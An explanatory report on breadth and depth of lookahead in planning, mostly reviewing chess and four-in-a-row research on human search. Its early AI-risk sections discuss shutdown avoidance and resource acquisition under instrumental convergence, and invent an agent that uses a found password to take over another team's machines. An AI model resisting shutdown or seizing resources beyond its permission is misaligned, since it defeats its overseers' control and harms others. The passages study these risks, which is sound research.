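# Breadth and Depth of Lookahead in Planning and the Risks of AI Agents

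## What are breadth and depth of lookahead, and why might they bear on the risks of AI agents?

Lookahead is working out the consequences of possible actions before taking one. Chess players do it when they imagine a move, the opponent's reply and the move after that, and so does anyone who compares two ways of getting to an airport. Breadth of lookahead is the number of alternatives a planner considers at a decision point, and depth is the number of steps ahead a line of search reaches. A planner with limited time has to give up some of one to get more of the other. Psychologists have studied how people balance the two since the 1940s, mostly in chess, and since 2024 researchers have begun to measure this balance inside neural networks and in the written reasoning of language models. Lookahead may matter for AI safety because some of the harmful plans that worry researchers, such as avoiding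 shutdown to finish a task, bring a benefit only several steps after the first one.

### The search tree

Suppose a traveller in New York has a meeting in Boston at nine tomorrow morning. She could take a train tonight, fly at dawn, or drive. The train would arrive late at night, and she could then stay at a hotel or sleep on a friend's sofa. If she flies, she can take a taxi or the subway from the airport. These possibilities form a *search tree*, a branching set of action sequences that starts from the present situation. Each situation in the tree is a *node*. "In New York this afternoon" is the root, and "in Boston at eleven at night with nowhere to sleep" is a node one step below it. Her *root breadth*, the number of options she considers for the very next action, is three, and her search is two steps deep.

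She immediately rules out driving because her car is unreliable, so she never works out where she would park. Dropping a branch without exploring it further is called *pruning*. She also doesn't think as far ahead as breakfast. The nodes where a search stops are its leaves, and her estimate of how good it would be to end up at each one is the *leaf evaluation*. Suppose she rates the hotel 8 out of 10, the sofa 5, the taxi 7 and the subway 3. The train is then worth 8, because she would choose the hotel on arrival, and the flight is worth 7, because she would take the taxi, so she books the train. Carrying values from later situations back to the present choice is called *backup*.

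People use "depth" for different quantities. A search that follows one line for ten steps and nine others for one step each has a maximum depth of 10 and a mean depth of 1.9, and the line it prefers may be only one step long. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures depth as the maximum number of steps ahead and breadth as the number of candidate first moves. Depth figures from two studies are comparable only if both studies measured depth the same way.

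### Backup against an opponent

In two-player games the unit of depth is the *ply*, one move by one player, so a move and its reply make two plies. Backup also changes, because the opponent picks every second move and will pick what is worst for the planner. The standard rule, minimax, gives each node s a value V(s) from a leaf evaluation h(s):

- V(s) = h(s) if s is a leaf;
- V(s) = the highest value among the nodes just below s, if the planner is to move;
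- V(s) = the lowest value among them, if the opponent is to move.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon worked through a small example by hand. White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine end positions. The lowest evaluation among the positions that follow White's first move is +1. The lowest is −7 for the second move and −6 for the third. White plays the first move because its minimum is the highest, which gives the starting position a value of +1.

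A second case shows how searching one more ply can change the choice of move. Suppose a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1, as in Shannon's scoring, and White's queen can take a pawn that another black pawn defends. White is 1 point up right after the capture but 8 points down once Black recaptures. If the alternative is a quiet move worth 0, a planner that searches one ply takes the pawn, while one that searches two plies makes the quiet move. The first planner is *myopic*, meaning that it considers only near consequences when choosing.

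A planner can search deeply and still choose myopically, so how far it searches and how far ahead the search influences its choice are separate measurements. Chen and colleagues describe a family of backup rules in which a node's value is a weighted mix of its own evaluation and the value backed up from the nodes below it. When the weight on the backed-up value is 1, the rule is full minimax, and when it is 0, the planner ignores everything beyond the first move, however many later positions it has examined.

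### Why more breadth means less depth

The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of the psychology by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, expresses this as Kᴺ possible sequences for K options at each of N decisions. Shannon took about 30 legal moves as typical of a chess position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities after one move by each side and some 10¹²⁰ over a game of 40 moves. A machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

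So a planner keeps only some options and stops at some depth. If it keeps w options at each of d steps, it ends up with about wᵈ end points to evaluate. A budget of 4,096 end points can go in quite different directions:

| Options kept at each step | Steps ahead | End points | All nodes below the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 4,096 | 4,160 |
| 8 | 4 | 4,096 | 4,680 |
| 4 | 6 | 4,096 | 5,460 |
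| 2 | 12 | 4,096 | 8,190 |

Extra computing power increases depth only slowly. Doubling it lets a planner that keeps two options at each step look one step further ahead, but a planner that keeps eight gains only a third of a step. Increasing breadth also takes much more computation. A planner that keeps 4 options at each of 6 steps has 4,096 sequences to consider. Keeping a fifth option at every step raises that number to 15,625, while looking one step further ahead instead raises it to 16,384.

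The formula assumes that a planner considers the same number of options at every step, which real searches rarely do. A planner could consider 64 options for its next action and then only 2 at each of six later steps, which also comes to 4,096 end points but reaches seven steps ahead. Shannon had already seen the appeal of uneven search. The Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists* describes two strategies in his work. "Type A" considers every move to a fixed depth, while "Type B" uses knowledge of chess to follow the more promising lines further. Type B gets its depth by pruning, so it depends on the pruning rule correctly identifying which lines are promising.

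Breadth and depth alone do not fully describe a planner, because two programs that match on both can still prune different branches, score the leaves differently, or give later values different weight in the final choice. This report uses *search profile* to mean the combination of breadth, depth, number of nodes, pruning, leaf evaluation and backup. The term is not standard in any of the fields involved.

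### Three things that "horizon" can mean

Discussions of AI agents often use "long-horizon" for three properties that can vary separately.

The depth of lookahead at the moment of choice differs from the *optimisation horizon*, which is how far into the future a system is trained to pursue rewards. For example, a chess program might search only two plies ahead but evaluate the positions it reaches using a function trained on who eventually won. Its lookahead is two plies deep, but its optimisation horizon is the whole game. Conversely, a route planner may search hundreds of turns ahead while giving no weight to what happens after arrival.

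The last is the length of task an agent can finish, which is what most headlines about AI progress refer to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each of its test tasks takes a human expert and fits a curve for how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling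 roughly every 3.6 months. Equal multiples in task length are not equally difficult, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

None of this shows how far ahead an agent looks. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems. An agent could do much of this work by remembering what it has tried and dealing with whatever breaks next, looking only a step or two ahead. Deeper planning may well help with long tasks, but task length is at best indirect evidence that an agent plans deeply.

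### Instrumental strategies and agentic planning

An *instrumental strategy* is a course of action valued for what it makes possible later, such as getting a degree or saving money. The worry about AI is that some instrumental strategies are useful for nearly any goal but harmful to people.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own standard. This is a simple form of lookahead,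 because the robot judges a present action by its later outcome. The robot also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, since these help with almost every goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the case for self-protection to a conditional that, Omohundro reports, a nine-year-old nephew can understand and explain to friends.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that several instrumental values are such that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and most people have good reason to file tax returns without feeling any urge to. Two of Bostrom's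 qualifications are relevant to lookahead. The argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and an agent has to recognise an instrumental value before acting on it, which Bostrom expected to become more likely with intelligence. Others have since tried to prove versions of the thesis mathematically, and critics dispute how much the theorems imply about trained systems.

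Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies the argument to systems that engage in *agentic planning*, meaning that they use a model of the world to form plans that serve their objectives, and then carry those plans out. An example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The definition also covers the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero. It excludes reflexes, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove, and thermostats. It also excludes a language model that writes out a business plan on request, unless the model chooses its words to bring about some objective of its own. A system qualifies if its behaviour is close enough to planning that one can predict it on that basis, even if its objectives are not long-term and it does not plan all the time.

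Carlsmith adds a separate condition, strategic awareness, which requires the system's model of the world to cover what would follow from gaining power or from humans trying to switch the system off. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but does not meet this condition, because its model covers only the Go board. Searching more broadly or deeply would therefore never lead it to consider preventing a shutdown.

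### How the shape of a search could matter

Harmful instrumental strategies tend to be hard for a limited search to find, because they usually set an agent back before they benefit it and are often one unusual option among many ordinary ones.

In an invented example, a software agent is short of computing power for its task. It could shrink the job, tidy the code, ask for more machines, and so on. It could also use a password it has come across to take over another team's machines. At first glance the takeover looks only seventh best, and its benefit appears at the sixth step, after several steps of effort and risk. A planner that keeps the 4 best-looking options at each of 6 steps looks far enough ahead, but it discards the takeover at the first step. A planner that keeps 8 options at each of 4 steps includes the takeover, but evaluates it before the benefit appears. Both planners use 4,096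 end points, and both miss the plan. Keeping 8 options at all 6 steps would find it, but would take 64 times as many end points.

An uneven search might find the strategy with fewer end points. Eight options at the root and three at each of the five later steps give 1,944 end points, and the search would still include the theft if its later stages rank among the top three options each time. If the leaf evaluation gives a high score to any situation with more computing power, the planner does not even need to reach the sixth step. So the total amount of search is a poor guide to whether the planner finds the strategy, and in this example the pruning rule and the leaf evaluation matter as much as breadth and depth.

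The closest published statement of this idea is in a later essay by Carlsmith on what has to be true before an AI system "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend. Two of the conditions are that the system's search over plans includes a rogue option, and that the system cares about consequences far enough ahead for it to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may have no time to profit from hacking into extra machines. Carlsmith also separates two reasons why a rogue plan might never come up. The system may be like an honest employee who never thinks of embezzling and would reject the idea if it arose, or like someone without a conscience who fails to notice that robbing an elderly neighbour would be profitable. Relying on the second reason is more worrying, because safety then depends on the system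 continuing to make mistakes by its own standards.

An agent may also find a rogue plan without choosing it. In Carlsmith's account, the choice depends on how good the best harmless option is, how likely the rogue plan is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how strongly the agent objects to what it would have to do along the way. So it is hard to predict whether more search would make the agent more or less likely to choose a rogue plan. A deeper search may reach the point where a theft pays off, or continue to the point where someone discovers it. A broader search may turn up both the theft and a harmless option that the agent prefers.

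This is a way of framing research, not an established theory. Carlsmith did not quantify breadth or depth in his conditions, and the psychologists who measured lookahead in chess players were not studying harm. Any claim that a particular breadth and depth of search makes an AI agent more dangerous is therefore an inference that combines measurements from psychology with arguments about AI risk.

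## How do strong and weak chess players differ in their search?

Psychologists have found that stronger chess players look slightly further ahead on average than weaker ones, and that Masters tend to consider fewer first moves than club players. In several experiments, the stronger players did not examine reliably more positions. In very complicated positions, however, the best players searched far more than weaker ones.

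Researchers measure chess skill with the Elo rating, which is based on tournament results. The average rating is about 1500 points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has a 76% chance of winning, according to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011). The studies below use the labels Class B (1600 to 1800 points), Class A (1800 to 2000), Expert (2000 to 2200) and Master (above 2200). International masters usually have at least 2400 points and grandmasters at least 2500.

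### De Groot's experiments

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the founding study in 1946; its English title is *Thought and Choice in Chess*. He gave each player an unfamiliar position and asked for the best move, as in a tournament game. The players had to think aloud, without touching the pieces, while he took notes. A researcher can turn such a record, called a *protocol*, into a search tree by noting every move the player mentions.

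In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment and printed a complete protocol from one Expert. The player spent two minutes taking in the position and then went through 12 *episodes*, each a line of play that normally starts with a first move. He considered eight first moves, mentioned 52 positions and looked at most nine plies ahead. The longest line in each episode averaged 3.7 plies. After 13 minutes he advanced a pawn, which Gobet scored at 1 on a scale from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one. White could have won by capturing with a bishop. The player imagined that capture later in three of his lines but never considered playing it first.

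De Groot had comparable data from five world-class grandmasters and five Experts for the position he used most. The grandmasters considered 4.2 first moves on average and the Experts 3.4. They examined 35 and 31 positions respectively, and their longest lines averaged 6.8 and 6.6 plies. However, the grandmasters' moves scored 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, while the Experts' scored 2.6. The grandmasters also decided faster, in less than ten minutes compared with nearly 13. De Groot concluded that the difference lay in perception and knowledge. In his view, world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

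### Recognised patterns or deeper search?

De Groot also tested memory and found a large difference. After looking at a position for a few seconds, grandmasters and masters could rebuild it almost perfectly, while weaker players could not. Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test in *Perception in Chess* with a Master, a Class A player and a beginner. After five seconds with a position from the middle of a real game, the Master put about 16 of roughly 25 pieces on the right squares, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the Master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

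Chase and Simon inferred that the Master remembered familiar groups of pieces, which they called *chunks*. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, a player who recalls 20 pieces must store about four in each. In their theory, recognising a pattern also brings to mind moves that tend to work there, so a Master's search tree can be small and still contain good moves. The memory result has held up well, although later experiments found that stronger players also remember random positions slightly better. But a memory test does not measure search, so Chase and Simon inferred the link between chunks and good moves.

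The psychologist Dennis Holding disputed this account in *The Psychology of Chess Skill* (1985). He argued that a comparison of only five grandmasters with five Experts could easily miss a real difference in search. The Experts, de Groot's weaker group, were also much stronger than the average tournament player.

In *Search in Chess* (1981), Neil Charness had already found a difference in a wider sample, with average depth rising by about half a ply for every 200 rating points. His players ranged from 1284 to 2004 points, so the best would have looked a little under two plies further ahead than the weakest. Hardly any were as strong as de Groot's Experts, and Charness suggested that the two results could both be right if depth increases up to Expert level and then stays the same. He later followed one player for nine years, during which the player's rating rose from 1600 to 2300, and found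 no significant increase in depth. The 1981 rate would imply a gain of about 1.75 plies. One player's results are too noisy to rule out that gain, but they are a reason to doubt that people improve at chess mainly by learning to look further ahead.

Stronger players apparently find patterns even in partly random positions while analysing them. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) describes a 1982 experiment in which Holding and Reynolds showed players such positions. Stronger players did not remember them better after eight seconds, yet they chose better moves after a few minutes of thought, so their skill seemed not to depend on familiar patterns. Schultetus and Charness repeated the experiment in 1999 and added a second memory test after the players had chosen their moves. On this test, the stronger players did remember more. The first test came before the players had analysed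 the positions, so it could not detect patterns they found later.

By then the two sides disagreed less than the argument suggested. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) accepted that stronger players search slightly deeper, but saw no evidence that stronger players search more widely. They also pointed out that Chase and Simon had never limited recognition to the position on the board. A player who imagines a move can also recognize familiar patterns in the resulting position, and these suggest the next move. Deeper search is therefore compatible with the chunk theory. Holding's theory combined search, evaluation and general knowledge, but he never specified it precisely enough to predict how much deeper a stronger player should search.

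### Gobet's replication

In 1986 Gobet gave de Groot's main position to 51 Swiss men and excluded three who already knew it. The remaining 48 formed four groups of 12. Each player had up to 30 minutes to choose a move while thinking aloud in French or German. The task came at the end of a study on how players react when they seem to lose control over their results, and some had just received false feedback. Gobet found that the feedback had no significant effect on the measures of search.

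| Average per player | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 2317 | 2101 | 1903 | 1699 | (defines the groups) |
| Quality of chosen move (0 to 5) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | Yes |
| First moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Mean depth (plies) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Maximum depth (plies) | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 | No |
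| Positions examined | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 | No |
| Minutes taken | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 | No |

Masters and Class A players examined almost the same number of positions, but the Masters considered half as many first moves and looked more than a ply deeper on average. Dividing the averages gives about 18 positions per first move for Masters and about nine for Class A players. Class B players also considered more first moves than the Masters and looked less deeply, but they may have searched less overall, so the difference may not be only a trade of depth for breadth.

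Masters and Class A players appear to look equally far ahead when only maximum depth is measured. The deepest line in the experiment, 23 plies, came from a Class A player, while no Master went beyond 14. The Masters more often looked a moderate distance ahead, and Gobet suggested that regularly seeing slightly more than the opponent may help more than an occasional very long line.

Mean search depth rose by about 0.6 ply per 200 rating points. This is close to the half a ply that Charness found, although the positions were different and most of the players were stronger. Depth rose by 0.4 ply from Expert to Master, about half as much as between the lower levels. Depth may level off at high skill, or the smaller increase may be due to chance, since each group had only 12 players.

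Other comparisons are uncertain for the same reason. The number of first moves considered differed reliably only between Masters and Class A players, and mean depth only between Masters and Class B players. Experts did not differ reliably from any other group on any measure. Players at the same level also varied widely, and individual counts ranged from 177 positions for one Master to four for one Class A player. The lower count for Class B may therefore reflect a real difference that the experiment was too small to confirm.

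Gobet also tested how much of the stronger players' advantage in move quality could be explained by search. Rating accounted for 29% of the variation in move quality, and still accounted for 18% after he controlled for mean depth, maximum depth and number of positions. The size and depth of the search trees therefore explain only part of the advantage. Pattern recognition is a plausible source of the rest, but the experiment did not measure it directly.

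### Going back to the same move

Players often return to a move they have already examined. De Groot called this *progressive deepening*. He said they do it because they forget parts of what they worked out, and because something they discover in one line can change their view of another.

In the tenth episode of his protocol, for example, the Expert imagined a queen move, followed the line for several moves and decided that it won a pawn. In the next episode he tried a different reply to the same move and found that it gave Black active play. He changed his opinion of the move from good to bad because he looked at it again before going on to something else.

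Gobet counted how often players returned to a move they had already examined. Masters averaged 4.9 immediate returns to the move they had just examined, compared with 2.4 for Class A players and 1.7 for Class B. Class A players more often left a move, tried others and then came back, averaging 3.7 such returns against the Masters' 1.1. The differences in these averages were not statistically significant, but the most times a player investigated any single move in each way did differ reliably, in the same direction. Masters seem to stay with a promising move until they understand it, while weaker players jump between candidates. Because players deepen their analysis of a move over several passes, the length of any one line is a poor measure of how thoroughly they have analysed it.

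### Harder positions and less time

In a 1990 study, the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma found that search rose with skill and then fell, which neither side had expected. He gave players tactical positions and ten minutes for each. Players rated around 2200 searched the most, examining 52 positions at an average depth of 5.1 moves, while the international master and the grandmaster examined only 23 at an average depth of 3.6. These depths are in moves, so they can't be compared directly with the ply figures above. The study had very few players at the top of the scale, so the fall could simply reflect how those individuals think.

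Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, used much more complex positions and got a very different result. Stronger players searched deeper and faster and examined more positions, and the figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times higher than in earlier studies. De Groot's position may have been too easy to show what a master can do. In that position, a player who knows enough to judge the final positions can establish that White is winning without looking more than nine plies ahead.

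The sample behind this result was probably tiny. *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, a doctoral thesis by Campitelli (2003), reports a matching set of experiments with a grandmaster, an international master, an Expert and a Class B player. One experiment tested whether players can keep track of an imagined position. The board on the screen stayed fixed while moves appeared beside it in chess notation, and the players had to follow the moves in their heads and say which piece now stood on a given square. The grandmaster was right 84% of the time, the international master 68%, the Expert 43% and the Class B player 24%. When meaningless shapes replaced the pieces and moved at random, the grandmaster's score fell to 34% and the others' to between 20% and 26%. With one player per level, this is only suggestive, but knowledge could make deep search possible by helping players keep track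 of the position, since they gain nothing by imagining further moves once they have lost track of it.

In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) judged that their results supported de Groot's overall conclusions, despite differences in search speed. They gave two positions to 22 players, half of them grandmasters or international masters. These titled players searched faster than the Experts and Class A players, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies.

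The most likely explanation is that strong players adjust their search to the position, as Chassy and Gobet conclude from the literature as a whole. Experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when it is complex and they have time. Russek and colleagues (2025) similarly found that players thought longer about moves where extra computation brought more benefit. A player may therefore be able to search much more than a measurement from one position shows.

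Researchers have also studied games in which players have little time to search. Gobet and Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) analyzed world champion Garry Kasparov's games against teams of up to eight masters and grandmasters at once. Kasparov had far less time per move than his opponents, but he played at roughly the level of the world's six best players. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more to such skill than looking ahead does. One exceptional player is limited evidence for this conclusion, and even Kasparov played somewhat worse than usual in these games.

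Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a larger set of games in 2003. They used a chess program to count serious mistakes by top grandmasters and found 5.02 per 1,000 moves in classical games, at about three minutes a move, and 6.85 in rapid games, at less than 30 seconds. They saw this increase as a sign that search matters. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that a 36.5% increase in blunders is small given that thinking time was cut by a factor of six. He admitted that nobody had predicted how large the increase should be, so the figures cannot resolve the disagreement. The program also caught only gross errors, whereas top players often lose by accumulating small ones. Still, the data show that grandmasters avoid most serious blunders even with little time to search.

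### What thinking aloud leaves out

Nearly all the figures for breadth and depth in this section depend on what players said. A player can recognise and reject a move too quickly to mention it, and Chase and Simon thought that players probably could not introspect on the perception involved. If this happens more often with Masters, their 3.2 first moves may understate how many they considered, and some of the gap between them and Class A players would come from the method. Players' thinking also does not always fit a search tree. Saariluoma and Hohlfeld found that about 12% of the moves players imagined were *null moves*, in which one side skips a turn. Someone who plans to bring the queen over and then the knight, without working out any replies, has planned two moves but has not searched three plies as a chess program would.

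Search depth is also hard to compare across studies. De Groot reported no mean depth, so Holding estimated it by dividing the number of positions by the number of episodes. For the Expert whose protocol appears above, this method gives 4.3 plies, while averaging the longest line in each episode gives 3.7. That difference is as large as the effect of 200 rating points. Campitelli also noted that experimenters using think-aloud cannot control how deeply or widely a player searches. Later researchers avoided some of these problems by fitting models to people's moves in a simpler game, four-in-a-row.

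### How knowledge can lengthen or shorten a search

*Template theory*, which Gobet developed with Simon from chunk theory, explains why skill is inconsistently related to search. With practice, chunks that a player sees often grow into *templates*. A template has a fixed core, such as a typical arrangement of pawns, and slots for details that vary from game to game. It can also include likely moves, plans and an evaluation of the position.

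This knowledge makes deep search easier because the player doesn't have to work out candidate moves from scratch, can imagine a familiar sequence as a unit, and can update the imagined position by changing what is in the slots. But the player can also use an evaluation to decide when to stop, since someone who recognises an endgame as won has no reason to play it out mentally. Gobet suspected that the Class A player who went 23 plies deep lacked this ability and kept going until he reached an endgame simple enough to judge. On this account, stronger players needed less depth because they were better at evaluating the leaves of the search tree.

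Gobet used the theory to explain Saariluoma's inverted U. Players may first learn which moves go with which patterns, which lets them search faster and deeper, and only later learn reliable evaluations, which reduce the need to search. He suggested that the Swiss Masters showed no such decline because they were weaker than Saariluoma's best players.

A different explanation comes from SEARCH, a computer model Gobet published in 1997. It simulates how a player with a given number of chunks would search, but doesn't play chess itself. Each imagined move takes two seconds, and the mental image gradually blurs. A line ends when the image becomes too unclear, or when the simulated player reaches an evaluation or can't think of another move. With 150,000 chunks, about grandmaster level, templates supply 62% of the moves, chunks 23% and slower rules of thumb 15%. Average depth in the model keeps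 increasing with skill, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Small simulated groups vary so much that some stronger groups search less than weaker ones by chance. If the model is right, the inverted U may not exist, and studies with so few top players cannot show which explanation is right.

Knowledge can also mislead strong players. When Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, they usually chose the familiar one, even though the other took fewer moves. Opening moves are an extreme case of knowledge replacing search. Chassy and Gobet examined 76,562 games to see how long players followed published opening theory, and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. They describe this knowledge as compiled search, because generations of players have already worked out the consequences. A master can therefore play a move that helps only much later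 in the game without looking ahead.

Template theory allows knowledge to either lengthen or shorten a search, so it can fit almost any comparison between strong and weak players after the fact. A better test keeps the players the same and varies their knowledge. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić and colleagues gave expert players problems from openings they specialised in and from openings they did not play. Within their speciality, the players performed about as well as players rated 200 points higher. They also searched more deeply and less broadly there than in unfamiliar openings.

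## What do fitted models of human planning show?

Models fitted to people's choices suggest that players look further ahead with practice, but barely look ahead in games that are new to them. People also tend to stop considering a sequence of actions once it brings a large loss, and they put less effort into planning when the future is unpredictable. These studies avoid the main weakness of the chess research because they did not require people to think aloud. However, every estimate of depth depends on the model used to produce it, and few of the studies measured breadth.

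### Inferring a search from choices

Nobody can observe planning directly, so researchers mostly infer it by fitting a model, as Kuperwajs and colleagues explain. They write a program that chooses moves by some kind of search, with adjustable settings such as how long it searches and how readily it drops a branch. For each person, they find the settings that make the program most likely to choose the moves the person chose. They then test the program on moves they left out of the fitting. If it predicts those well, they use the program's search depth as their estimate of the person's.

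In the earlier example of a queen and a defended pawn, a player who never takes the pawn may be looking two plies ahead, or may have learned to leave defended pawns alone. A single choice isn't enough to tell deeper search from better evaluation. Researchers need many choices, including some in positions where the two explanations predict different moves.

Chess has so far been too complicated for this method, and Kuperwajs and colleagues found no model that reproduces human chess planning step by step. The most detailed work uses a simpler game.

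### The four-in-a-row model

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so players can't search it exhaustively, but a few simple patterns are enough to judge a position roughly. Researchers have since given the same game to language models.

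The model chooses a move as follows:

1. With a small probability it has a lapse and plays a random move. Otherwise it goes on.
2. It overlooks some patterns on the board. Each one has the same chance of dropping out, and stays out for the whole decision.
3. It goes to the end of the line that currently looks best for both sides. At the start, this is simply the position on the board.
4. It adds every legal move from there, evaluates the resulting positions, and prunes any move whose value is too far below the best one.
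5. It backs up the new values by minimax, which may change which line looks best.
6. It stops with a fixed probability and plays the best first move. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

The evaluation in step 4 adds up patterns. When Black is to move, the value of a position s is

V(s) = centre(s) + C × (Black's patterns) − (White's patterns) + noise.

The first term rewards having pieces near the middle. The patterns are two adjacent pieces, two separated pieces, three in a row and four in a row, each with its own weight. The factor C accounts for the fact that the same pattern can be worth more to the player whose turn it is. That player can win at once with three in a row, but can still block the opponent's three in a row. The noise is a random number drawn separately for each position.

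Steps 3 to 5 are a *best-first search*. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, valued at 2.3 and 1.8. The model follows the first and finds three replies for White, which leave positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White would choose the reply worth 0.3, so the value of Black's first move falls to 0.3. The second move now has the higher value, so the model examines it next. The search can therefore leave a move and come back to it later, as chess players do when they think aloud.

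The model has ten settings: five pattern weights (counting the centre), the factor C, the pruning threshold, and the probabilities of stopping, overlooking a pattern and having a lapse. So much of the process is random that no formula gives the probability of a particular move. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore ran the model repeatedly and compared its moves with the player's. Fitting it to one person took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

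### How well the model predicts people

In games between 40 people, the model exactly predicted 40.8% of the moves held back from fitting. Choosing free squares at random would do far worse, since the board starts with 36 of them. The model did less well on a harder test, in which people chose between two moves in positions picked to be difficult. It predicted 58.6% of these choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Thirty people who knew the game also watched short sequences of moves and judged whether humans or the model had played them. They were right only 55.4% of the time.

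None of this proves that people search a tree, because a different process could lead to the same moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues found stronger evidence in data they did not use to fit the model. After they added a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change, people's thinking times were longer for moves where the model built larger trees. The correlation was 0.35, so most of the variation in thinking time is unexplained. In a separate experiment, they tracked the eye movements of ten people, and the squares people looked at matched those in the model's search with a correlation of 0.54. People looked most at squares the model would use in the next move or two, but the link was detectable up to seven moves ahead.

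The researchers also compared the model with 22 alternatives. Versions without tree search and versions that never overlooked anything predicted people's moves less well. In one position, the version without search preferred a losing move, and one could see that another move would draw only by following a forced sequence of ten moves.

### What practice changes

van Opheusden and colleagues define planning depth as the length of the line that looks best when the search stops, averaged over 5,482 positions from real games. Most people came out at between 4 and 6 plies.

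That figure is probably higher than the depth to which people actually plan. The model stops searching at random, so it often continues after its decision has settled, and adding the rule for stopping early gives lower depths. Noise also accumulates along a line, which makes the later moves in the model's plan much vaguer than the first few. The link between depth and skill is better supported, because it appeared in every version of the model in which depth could vary.

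In the main experiment on learning, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their ratings rose by 90 points on average, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply overall. People also overlooked fewer patterns, while the quality of their pattern weights fell slightly. The researchers attributed 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, and estimated that the change in weights lost players about 7 points. The standard errors on the two gains are 11 and 12 points, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

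The players also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so extra thinking time does not explain why they searched deeper. In a memory test, people who had taken part in the learning experiment and people new to the game saw positions for ten seconds and then rebuilt them. In one position, 84% of the experienced players restored a row of three, compared with 42% of the novices. van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that people who perceive such patterns more clearly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper. This fits the view from chess that recognising patterns and searching deeply support each other.

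Deeper search doesn't always produce better play. Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Search depth rose by about 0.6 ply from the shortest limit to the longest, as expected if depth reflects how much people think, but playing strength did not improve. According to the fitted model, people with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit. The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it separately.

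The learning results also held outside the laboratory. A mobile app collected nearly 11 million games from 1.2 million users, and the researchers analysed 1,000 users who had each played at least 100 games. Between the first 20 games and the last 20, depth rose by about 0.9 ply and ratings by about 90 points, close to the laboratory figures. The app users' pattern weights also improved. Those weights were initially worse than the laboratory players', who may have had little left to learn about which patterns matter.

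### What the model leaves open about breadth

The model evaluates every legal move at each position it expands. If breadth counts all the moves evaluated, breadth at the root is therefore the number of free squares, for novices and experts alike. The model then prunes any move whose value is more than a threshold below that of the best move, so the number of moves it keeps varies. With a threshold of 3, it keeps two moves if the values are 5, 4, 1.5 and −2, but all four if they are 5, 4.8, 4.5 and 4. The same person can thus search narrowly when one or two moves stand out and widely when the choice is unclear.

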